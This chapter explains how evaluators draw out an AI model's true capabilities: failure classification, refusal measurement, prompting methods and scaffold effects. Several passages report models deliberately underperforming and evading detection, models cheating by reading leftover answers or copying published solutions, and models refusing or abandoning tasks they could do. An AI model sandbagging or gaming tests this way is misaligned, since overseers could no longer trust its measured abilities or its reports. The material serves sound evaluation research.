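METR sorts failures by what it would take to fix them. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability and can be removed with a small fix that works on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, or the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left.

A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or fails to use information from earlier in a long task. A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause trouble on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but it might make more mistakes elsewhere if told to check less.

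Habits can be harder to classify than bugs. METR suggests that a habit is spurious if an attentive non-expert could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. If Heron always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, one extra instruction may be enough to correct it. If it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, the problem is probably poor judgement, which METR would class as a real failure.

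How the evaluator should handle a failure also depends on whether it appears in the development set or the test set. The evaluator tries out improvements on the tasks in the development set, then uses the separate tasks in the test set to produce the final score.

| Class | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix it | Fix it and rerun the task, repair the run and continue from there, or count the run as a success |
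| Real | Try to remove it with training or a better scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Look for a reasonable general fix, or decide to treat it as spurious | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluator has decided to treat it as spurious |

The rules are stricter on the test set because fixing a real failure there could reveal part of the answer. Restoring missing instructions gives Heron only what it should have had from the start.

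A third party can check how the evaluators sorted the failures by reading the test transcripts. Every run counted as a failure should come with an explanation of what went wrong, and the cause should be a real failure or a tradeoff. The reviewer also checks that one of three things is true: the cause did not appear on the development set, the evaluators tried and failed to fix it there, or their fix did not carry over to the test set. METR also accepts failures that remain after the evaluators have dealt with the five biggest causes. The reviewer therefore also needs records of the work on the development set.

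### Evidence on whether fixes work

METR based the classes on its experience testing models. It said it had not confirmed by experiment that they were natural groupings or that failures in each would respond to fixes as expected.

METR later tried the scheme on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Human annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. Staff then took ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion and rewound each one to that point. They sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, then let the run continue. If the mistake came back, they corrected it again. Four of the ten runs succeeded. In three of the other six, the model got stuck repeating itself.

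Ten runs are too few to give a precise success rate, and a standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 12% to 74%. Some of the four might also have succeeded on an ordinary rerun. But the experiment shows that removing one failure may only expose another. Counting all ten runs as successes, which METR's rules allow for spurious failures, would have credited the model with six runs that still failed after the correction. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that wrongly treating failures as spurious can lead to an overestimate. Repairing and continuing a run takes more work than counting it as a success, but seems much safer.

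### Refusals, evasions and filters

Most safety training aims to make a model decline harmful requests, so refusals are most likely on the tasks that matter most when testing for dangerous capabilities. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the AI Security Institute examined 6,390 runs in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times. One model, B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It kept submitting apologies as answers, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute could not say whether B4 could solve the puzzles it had not attempted. More attempts would help if B4 refused at random, but not if it always refused the same puzzles.

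Partial or deliberately vague answers are harder to detect. A model may explain the general idea but leave out the detail that earns the marks, and so score the same as a model that doesn't know it. Developers now train some models to answer this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, compares a model trained to refuse harmful requests with one trained to give whatever help it safely can. Human reviewers rated the two about equally safe but found the second considerably more helpful. Counting refusals is less informative for the second model, because it may withhold dangerous detail without refusing.

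*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts answers into four groups: compliant and helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partial refusals and full refusals. Many vague answers would fall into the second group, but so would genuine attempts by a model that lacks the knowledge. To tell these apart, a tester can compare them with the model's answers to harmless questions that need similar knowledge. If Heron explains ordinary programming faults precisely but becomes vague whenever a fault affects security, it is probably withholding detail it could give.

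A model may also wrongly claim that it can't do something, for instance that it has no internet access when the scaffold provides a browser. The tester can check that claim against the list of tools in the transcript. A claim that the task is impossible needs more checking, because it may be true. The tester should confirm that the files and servers work and that a person or another model has solved the task. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an indirect refusal when a model abandons a task and says that it is unsolvable. A tester who applies this rule without those checks could mistake a real inability or a broken task for a refusal.

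Some models give up with plenty of budget left. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of labelled transcripts, contains 32 cases in which models did this without being told to. In one, the model stopped after using 50.2% of its tokens, although people and other models had completed the same task. A model that stops early may have run out of ideas, so unused budget does not prove that it could have succeeded. The best test is to let the run continue. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complains that developers sometimes leave such failures and badly formatted answers in their published results, even though users can fix both.

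Filters outside the model can stop a run even when the model would have answered. In the AI Security Institute's study, 31% of the transcripts from a model labelled B5 contained a usage policy warning from the developer. A tester who reads only the model's messages could miss such warnings, so the transcript should also record errors and warnings from the developer's servers.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

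People can't read every transcript in a large test, and keyword searches miss many refusals. Dubois and colleagues searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but found that models refused in too many ways for this to work. They then had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal, and persistent refusal with no attempt at the task. The labels were 99.0% accurate on 400 samples, but one of the researchers supplied the correct labels. The guide also names GPT-5 as the model that did the sorting, yet credits the score to Claude Sonnet 4.

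Basic counts can quickly show how common a problem is. The AI Security Institute first noticed B4's refusals when it read a sample of transcripts by hand. It then checked the lengths of all the transcripts and found that many of B4's were about 800 messages long. In those, 95% of the model's messages were refusals. Counts of tool calls showed that some models had stopped working and were writing long messages of resignation instead.

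Deliberate underperformance is harder to find, and some of it may leave no trace in a transcript. When METR tested automated monitors on MALT, the best caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. If 20 runs in 1,000 were bad, such a monitor would catch 16 to 18 of them and also flag 49 good runs, so people would still have to read everything it flagged. Most of METR's examples of underperformance came from models told to underperform, and METR warns that these are often obvious. Access to the model's reasoning greatly improved detection, because many of the signs did not appear in its output.

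### Measuring what lies behind a refusal

The simplest remedy is to report refusals separately from failed attempts. Suppose a model passes S of N tasks and refuses R. Its score without refusals would be between S/N, if it would have failed every task it refused, and (S + R)/N, if it would have passed them all. With 34 passes and 12 refusals out of 100 tasks, that range is 34% to 46%. Dropping the refused tasks from the total gives S/(N − R), or about 39%, but this is only right if the refused tasks were as easy as the others, which is doubtful because models don't refuse at random.

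Testing a helpful-only model can give a measured score instead of this range. However, its weights differ from those of the model on sale, and the extra or missing training may have changed its ability as well as its willingness. For example, it may use tools less reliably or lack improvements that the developer made late in training the product.

To check for this, the tester can give both models harmless tasks that need similar skills. Suppose ordinary Heron passes 62 of 100 harmless tasks and 34 dangerous ones, while the helpful-only version passes 61 and 46. The gap on the dangerous tasks is then probably due mostly to willingness. If the helpful-only version instead passes only 50 of the harmless tasks, it has probably lost some ability, and its score of 46 on the dangerous tasks may understate what Heron could do.

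*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* takes a similar precaution by testing general knowledge, common sense and mathematics alongside refusals. General tests could still miss a change confined to one field, such as virology.

Switching off external filters avoids this problem because the weights stay the same, though the model may still refuse. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled, as eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reported. To measure how such classifiers affect a score, a tester has to run the same tasks with them on and off, using the same model, scaffold and budget.

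A full comparison would test the ordinary and helpful-only models with filters on and off. The AI Security Institute had no such comparison for B4 in its 2025 results, so although it thought that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate if it hadn't refused, it couldn't show how much higher. A score with all safeguards on shows what the product will do for a customer who doesn't get past them, whereas a score without them is better evidence of the danger if the safeguards fail.

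### An audit of 100 tasks

Suppose Heron attempts each of 100 hacking tasks in a test set once and passes 34. The evaluators read all the transcripts, including the successful ones, and correct the score as follows. All the figures are invented.

| What the transcripts show | Runs | Correction | Passes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marking software rejected a correct answer | 3 | Count as passes | 37 |
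| A file needed for the task was missing | 4 | Restore it and rerun; 2 pass | 39 |
| Heron passed by reading an answer left in the test environment | 3 | Remove the answer and rerun; 1 passes | 37 |
| Heron stopped with more than half its budget left | 8 | Continue the runs; 3 pass | 40 |
| A filter blocked the run | 6 | Switch the filter off and rerun; 3 pass | 43 |
| Heron refused at the start | 12 | Run the helpful-only model; 5 pass | 48 |
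| Heron ran out of tokens by checking every step | 5 | None: a tradeoff with no general fix | 48 |
| Heron made mistakes in its reasoning | 28 | None: real failures | 48 |

The evaluators should publish at least two of these totals. With the faults in the test fixed, Heron can pass 40 tasks with its safeguards on and 48 without them. If the evaluators had counted all 33 spurious failures as successes, they would have reported 65. With a danger threshold of 50, Heron would count as dangerous at 65 but not at 48. Even 48 is too close to the threshold to be reassuring, because chance alone can easily move a result on 100 tasks by five points.

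The evaluators may rerun the refused, blocked and broken tasks because Heron never had a fair attempt at them. They should not rerun only the 28 tasks on which it reasoned badly, because it did have a fair attempt at those. If each rerun had a 10% chance of success, the score would rise by about three points without any improvement in elicitation. A protocol may allow two attempts, but only if it allows them on every task. The evaluators also must not tell Heron which flaw it missed or relax the marking after seeing its answers.

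The total of 48 combines results from two models. It is a valid score for a protocol that switches to the helpful-only model whenever ordinary Heron refuses, because the switch doesn't depend on knowing which answers are correct. The evaluators should still run the helpful-only model on all 100 tasks, since it might pass some that ordinary Heron attempted and failed.

Removing successes calls for more caution than removing failures, because a developer who wants a low score has a reason to dismiss successes. METR recommends changing and rerunning a task to rule out a false success only if there is a clear bug, or if a new trial with people shows that the task has become significantly easier. An answer left in the test environment would count as a bug. Evaluators should also check how correcting failed runs changes the score, because METR treats a significantly lower score after excluding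 or repeating runs as evidence of gaming.

How an audit counts doubtful successes can matter more than any other choice in it. In June 2026, METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

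## Prompts that brought out unreported abilities

After the audit, Heron still had 28 real failures. The evaluators can use the development set to look for ways to prevent similar failures, and the prompt is the easiest thing to change. Changing it alters the probabilities of every token that follows, although the weights stay the same. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers repeatedly found abilities in existing models that earlier tests had missed, in one case by adding a single sentence to the prompt.

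### Examples that show the task

Before 2020, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model on thousands of examples for it to do well on a particular task. An earlier model working from its prompt alone correctly answered only 4% of one set of factual questions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) expected larger models to do better. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, they tested OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then about ten times the size of comparable models. They compared zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, with few-shot prompts, which also contain solved examples, typically 10 to 100.

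LAMBADA, one of the tests Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3, requires the model to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word should end the sentence, so a model that continues the text gives some probability to words that would not end it. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved examples before each one. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one example it fell to 72.5%, perhaps because the model needs several to recognise the pattern. The new format also lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the study by almost 20 points.

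On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% without examples and 41.5% with them. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they can't have supplied most of the missing facts. GPT-3 must already have stored those facts, but the test without examples didn't bring them out. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model.

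### Room for intermediate steps

Few-shot prompts helped much less with problems that take several steps, and larger models often did no better. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was partly because the examples went straight from question to answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues added the working to eight examples and changed nothing else. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an ordinary example, the model answered 27. After an example that included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and so got the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the score of Google's PaLM model rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to figures reproduced in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022).

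Once the model has written "3", it can use that number to compute the next token, so it doesn't have to do the whole sum at once. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that the steps help only because extra tokens allow more computation, but when the model wrote a row of dots instead, the score was about the same as without the steps. The other was that the steps merely remind the model of relevant knowledge. In that case they should still help when they come after the answer, but they didn't.

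The method did not help models well below 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights), which wrote fluent but illogical steps. On the easiest problems, which need only one step, it improved results very little or made them worse. Even so, Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Researchers often credited this success to the models' skill at learning from examples. Kojima and colleagues took the examples away and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step", followed by a second prompt that asked for the final answer. They tested an OpenAI model on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that need several steps:

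| Prompt | Answer only | Steps before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples | 33.8% | 93.0% |

Adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the score by 61 points, while adding eight ordinary examples raised it by 16. The exact wording also mattered. Of nine sentences that encouraged reasoning, this one worked best and "The answer is after the proof" worked worst, with a score of 45.7%. A tester who tried only the worst sentence would have seen a large gain, but the score would still have been 33 points below the best.

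Another of their results shows how a poor baseline can exaggerate a technique's benefit. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the researchers asked for the final answer with the words "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. Most of the apparent gain came from how they asked for the answer, and all three higher scores are close to what guessing would give. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday life, the steps lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. The model often chose several options when it could not narrow them down to one.

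### Medprompt

By 2023 many researchers assumed that a general model could not match a specialist one in a field like medicine without intensive training on specialist material. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, challenged this with GPT-4 and a method they called Medprompt:

1. For each exam question, software finds similar questions in a training set and adds them to the prompt as solved examples.
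2. The examples include step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 has written itself. An earlier specialist system had relied on clinicians for this.
3. GPT-4 answers the question several times with the options in a different order, and the software takes the most common answer.

Medprompt raised the score on MedQA, which imitates the United States medical licensing exam, by nine points, to above 90% for the first time. It produced 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that each of the three parts contributed significantly to the improvement. The method contains no medical advice, and Nori and colleagues also applied it to exams in subjects such as law, accounting and philosophy.

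Besides better wording, however, Medprompt needs a bank of solved questions and has the model answer each new question several times. Its score indicates what an attacker could do with the model only if the attacker has a similar bank. An attacker may not easily find solved examples of a rare and dangerous task, although solved exam questions are easy to find.

### How much wording still matters

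Developers have since trained models to write intermediate steps without being asked. Usually, the model attempts many problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. With these models, the tester doesn't need to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, but has to decide whether to switch the reasoning on and how much of it to allow.

Wording still affects individual answers. In July 2026, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and on paraphrases of them. A model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks discarded any that changed the meaning. People who checked a sample agreed with the automatic verdicts in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers also removed chance from the models' choice of tokens, so that differences between answers would come from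 the wording. GPT-4.1 obtained these results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| How the researchers counted | Questions correct |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 38.3% |
| Most common result across the wordings | 38.4% |
| Correct on every paraphrase | 25.0% |
| Correct on at least one paraphrase | 49.2% |

Faghih and colleagues treat the last figure as an approximate upper limit on the model's latent knowledge. It can overstate usable ability, because it credits the model with the best wording for each question separately, chosen after the marking. Capability as defined earlier is the best average score under any one protocol, and

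average over questions of the best result for each ≥ best average under any one wording.

A user could reach 49.2% in practice only by recognising the correct answer among several wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer doesn't require this, but it barely improved on the original wording.

Luck can also raise the figure, because a model may have narrowed the answer down to a few plausible dates and switch between them as the wording changes. If each of eight wordings had an independent 10% chance of producing the right date, at least one would do so 57% of the time. Faghih and colleagues argue that a model is very unlikely to guess the answer to an open question, since even "What is the capital of France?" has thousands of possible answers, but this doesn't account for a model that has already ruled most of them out.

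The figure is a better guide when users can check the answers. Someone who gives Heron eight different prompts to repair a program can run all eight versions and keep the one that works. Repeated sampling of a single prompt raises the same issue.

Reasoning seems to reduce what a lucky choice of wording can add. Faghih and colleagues ran six Qwen-3 models with reasoning on and off. The four largest scored as follows on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

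| Model size (billions of parameters) | Reasoning off: original wording | Reasoning off: at least one paraphrase | Reasoning on: original wording | Reasoning on: at least one paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.7% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 74.7% |
| 8 | 47.4% | 68.3% | 72.9% | 79.8% |
| 14 | 62.6% | 74.3% | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| 32 | 65.2% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 87.6% |

For the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference between the original wording and the best paraphrase fell from 11.7 points to 2.7. It shrank for the other five models too, partly because they had fewer wrong answers left to correct. With reasoning off, the largest model correctly answered at least one paraphrase of 36.3% of the questions it got wrong in their original wording, compared with 38.0% with reasoning on. The comparison is also inexact because the two conditions cover somewhat different sets of questions.

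Reasoning did not help the models recall obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.0% with reasoning off and 3.2% with it on. A more elaborate prompt can also make results worse. When Faghih and colleagues told models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, GPT-4o's score fell from 20.9% to 18.4%. GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the prompt mostly made it guess more. It declined far fewer questions, so its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

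This is only partial evidence that hand-written prompts now raise scores less than they used to. The Qwen-3 comparison varied the wording of questions, so it doesn't show how much solved examples or detailed instructions help a reasoning model. Still, the largest gains of 2022 came from making models write out steps that reasoning models now write anyway. A tester is unlikely to find another sentence that adds 61 points, but describing the task badly can still lower a score by many points.

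### Which prompts to try first

A sensible order is to begin with the changes that are cheap and likely to help on any task:

1. State the whole task: what counts as success, the format of the answer, the tools and the budget. This prevents failures like the one on StrategyQA.
2. Compare the available reasoning settings. If the model has no reasoning mode, ask it to work step by step before answering.
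3. Compare no examples with a few solved ones. Kojima and colleagues found that eight worked arithmetic examples brought MultiArith accuracy to about 90%, but worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense managed only 27%. The examples should therefore match the task and its answer format.
4. Run the best prompt in four or five paraphrases. If the scores differ widely, wording is still a problem, and a machine search for prompts may be worth its cost.

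The most informative development tasks are those that the model solves on some runs and fails on others, because they quickly show whether a new prompt is better. Tasks that it always solves can't show an improvement. The tester should also keep some tasks that the model never solves, since any claim that the model can't do something depends on them, and should draw all the development tasks from the same kinds of task as the test set.

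Every prompt the tester tries is another chance to fit the quirks of the development tasks. Nori and colleagues guarded against this by hiding a random 20% of each dataset until they had finished designing Medprompt. It did marginally better on the hidden questions than on the rest, so they had no sign of overfitting. An invented result for Heron shows what overfitting looks like:

| Prompt | 50 development tasks | 100 test tasks |
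|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 40% | 39% |
| The same, with three solved examples | 46% | 44% |
| The same, with 20 rules based on Heron's development failures | 62% | 45% |

With the plain instructions, the model scores about the same on both sets, so the test tasks are probably no harder. The 20 rules add 22 points on the development set but only six on the test set, which suggests that most of them apply only to particular development tasks. Rules that mention a specific file or error message are a warning sign of this. The tester should report 45% for the prompt with the rules, because that prompt scored higher on the development set. If the tester rewrites the rules after seeing the test results, the test set becomes a second development set, and the next score must come from new tasks.

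## Tools, environments and scaffolds

Evaluators can prompt Heron to test each repair before submitting it, but Heron can't do so unless the scaffold lets it run code. Even with a good prompt, the score depends on which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can still see.

### The agent loop

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps with the help of tools. Each step follows roughly the same cycle:

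1. The scaffold puts together the text for the model to process: the task, a description of the tools and a record of earlier steps.
2. The model writes some reasoning, then requests an action or submits an answer.
3. The scaffold reads the request. If the format is wrong, it may return an error, ask again or end the run.
4. A tool carries out the action in the environment (the files, programs and network connections the agent can reach), and the scaffold adds the result to the record.
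5. If the record has become too long, the scaffold shortens it.
6. Unless the model has submitted an answer or reached a limit on turns, time or tokens, the cycle starts again.

Both the scaffold and the environment can lower a model's score. A command line lets a model run almost any program, but a scaffold may limit how long each command can take. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 642 software tasks with several scaffolds. One of these, mini-swe-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds, so a model has to run slower programs in the background and keep checking on them. An example of an environment problem occurred in 13 runs, when an agent rebuilt part of a program using one version of Node, which runs JavaScript, and the marking software crashed because it used another.

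Web browsing lets a model look up facts it doesn't know, but the model may also find the answers to the test. On an earlier version of the same tasks, one model copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those 351.

Limits on turns and time stop some runs before the model has finished. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found that each scaffold had its own typical failures with either model. OpenHands-SDK tended to run out of turns, while OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out.

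Good work can also fail because of the rules for submitting it. METR found that its marking software had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. Dan and colleagues avoided a similar problem by marking whatever code was present at the 50-minute deadline. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the deadline in 78 runs, 65 of which passed.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of a long task can outgrow it. The scaffold can then delete the oldest part of the record (truncation) or replace it with a summary (compaction). Compaction keeps some of the information that truncation would discard, though the summary may omit a detail that matters later.

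### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of forgetting

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and receives no rules or goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that people can solve every game, while the best model at its release in March scored 0.5%. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline:

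level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions to finish a level that people finish in 10 scores 25% on that level. Models can score slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the human baseline, and later levels count for more.

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games, uses 55 semi-private ones for its official scores, and reserves the remaining 55 for a competition. The official scaffold gave every model the same short instructions and no tools, because ARC Prize feared that scores from a more elaborate scaffold would reflect the ingenuity of the people who built it. In ARC Prize's tests, a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

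In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the scaffold. First, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Second, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than 42 boards would fit.

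OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, as it does in its own products. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as many tokens written. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible because the company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available.

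### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested both approaches itself when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games:

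| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best scores with the two scaffolds are 62.7% and 99.9%, at different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, changing the scaffold added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so small differences, such as that between 98.6% and 99.9%, mean little.

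The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, when Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the comparable figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface. It also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games this way. Sol's like-for-like score is 7.8%, but many news reports compare it with Astra's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison changes the scaffold as well as the model.

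Even those figures measure note-taking as well as skill at the games. Under the Standard harness, a model has to write down whatever it will need later. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact, so some of its lead over Sol may come from better note-taking. That is a real ability, but it matters less to users whose software keeps the record for them. The 99.9% score is the better estimate of the most Astra can do. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

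The Provider Adapter also differs from a scaffold built specifically for these games. According to the website Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to scaffolds made to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings that a developer makes available to all its customers.

### Checking a vendor's claim

Other companies have reported near-perfect scores with Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* promotes the company's open-source software for building agents, and compares its result with the model's official score of 30.16%. NVIDIA similarly claims 100% for its own agent.

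The Strands post says the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", which matches the number of public games. The official 30.16% score comes from the semi-private games, so the two figures appear to come from different tasks. ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, and it has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The difference between the public and semi-private games is hard to correct for. ARC Prize said in April that the public games were easier, but described them as harder in its later testing policy. Under the official scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. To show how much its software added, Strands would need to report Opus 5's score on the same 25 games without the software. The company's result is still useful evidence that Opus 5 can complete these games with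 the right tools, provided nothing in the set-up gave away the solutions.

Strands based its agent on a scaffold whose designers tested it more carefully. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that could already run code and save notes, then added a log of every board, action and result, which the agent could search with ordinary commands or its own programs. On the public games, the log raised scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points for the three models tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5). It helped most in games whose rules a player can't work out from the current board alone. Extra note-taking tools added little, perhaps because the log already held everything.

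Code execution lets an agent make more use of such a log. In one game, Fable 5 wrote a program that simulated the rules, replayed its past moves and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. When ARC Prize ran Astra in the same scaffold, the model wrote route-finding and combat programs for a maze game.

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

METR runs most of its time-horizon tests with two fairly general scaffolds. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics have asked whether METR underestimates models by not using Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR reported a test of this in a February 2026 note.

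ReAct, the simpler of METR's scaffolds, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it ran each model again in its developer's product. It estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping).

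| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Resamples in which the developer's scaffold did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The result is almost exactly even for Opus 4.5 and leans towards Triframe for GPT-5, but neither difference is statistically significant. METR also checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate.

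The transcripts suggest why the products had no clear advantage. People usually supervise Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan until it had ticked off every item, and in one task it used most of a limited number of queries without printing the results.

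The note doesn't fully answer the critics. A statistically insignificant difference can still be real, and METR says its versions of both products were unpolished. It also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a model OpenAI tuned for coding, though it doubts using it would have more than doubled the time horizon. Even a smaller gain could matter to someone trying to rule out a danger. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better.

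Claude Code did appear to help Opus 4.5 on another test. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the model scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Both the standard scaffold and the tasks differed from METR's. Agents could also find published solutions to the tasks in this version of the benchmark, so some of the 9.5-point gain may not reflect better engineering.

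### Separating the model from the scaffold

To separate the two effects, a tester has to run every model in every scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did this with five models and three scaffolds on questions that require web research, calculation and reading files. The scaffolds were ReAct, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a planner followed by an executor. Each model had three attempts at every question. These are the results on the harder questions, leaving out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service:

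| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace emphasises the 28-point range for Opus and concludes that better models are not necessarily less sensitive to the scaffold. But ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor, so the range reflects differences in tools as well as in the agent loop. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's score differs by only about one point between them, compared with 26 points for Haiku, the weakest model. Gemini's score differs by 11 points, so sensitivity doesn't fall steadily with ability in this comparison either.

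Two other choices limit the result. Starace switched off reasoning for all five models, and a model that can plan in its own reasoning might gain less from a separate planner. Counting the faulty runs as failures also shrinks Opus's range from 28 points to 14.

Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects when they ran three models in three scaffolds on all 642 of their software tasks. Two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, varied by less than two points across scaffolds. The third, Inkling, scored between 84.1% and 91.6%. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task. But all nine scores were above 84%, so even a much better scaffold could not have raised them by much.

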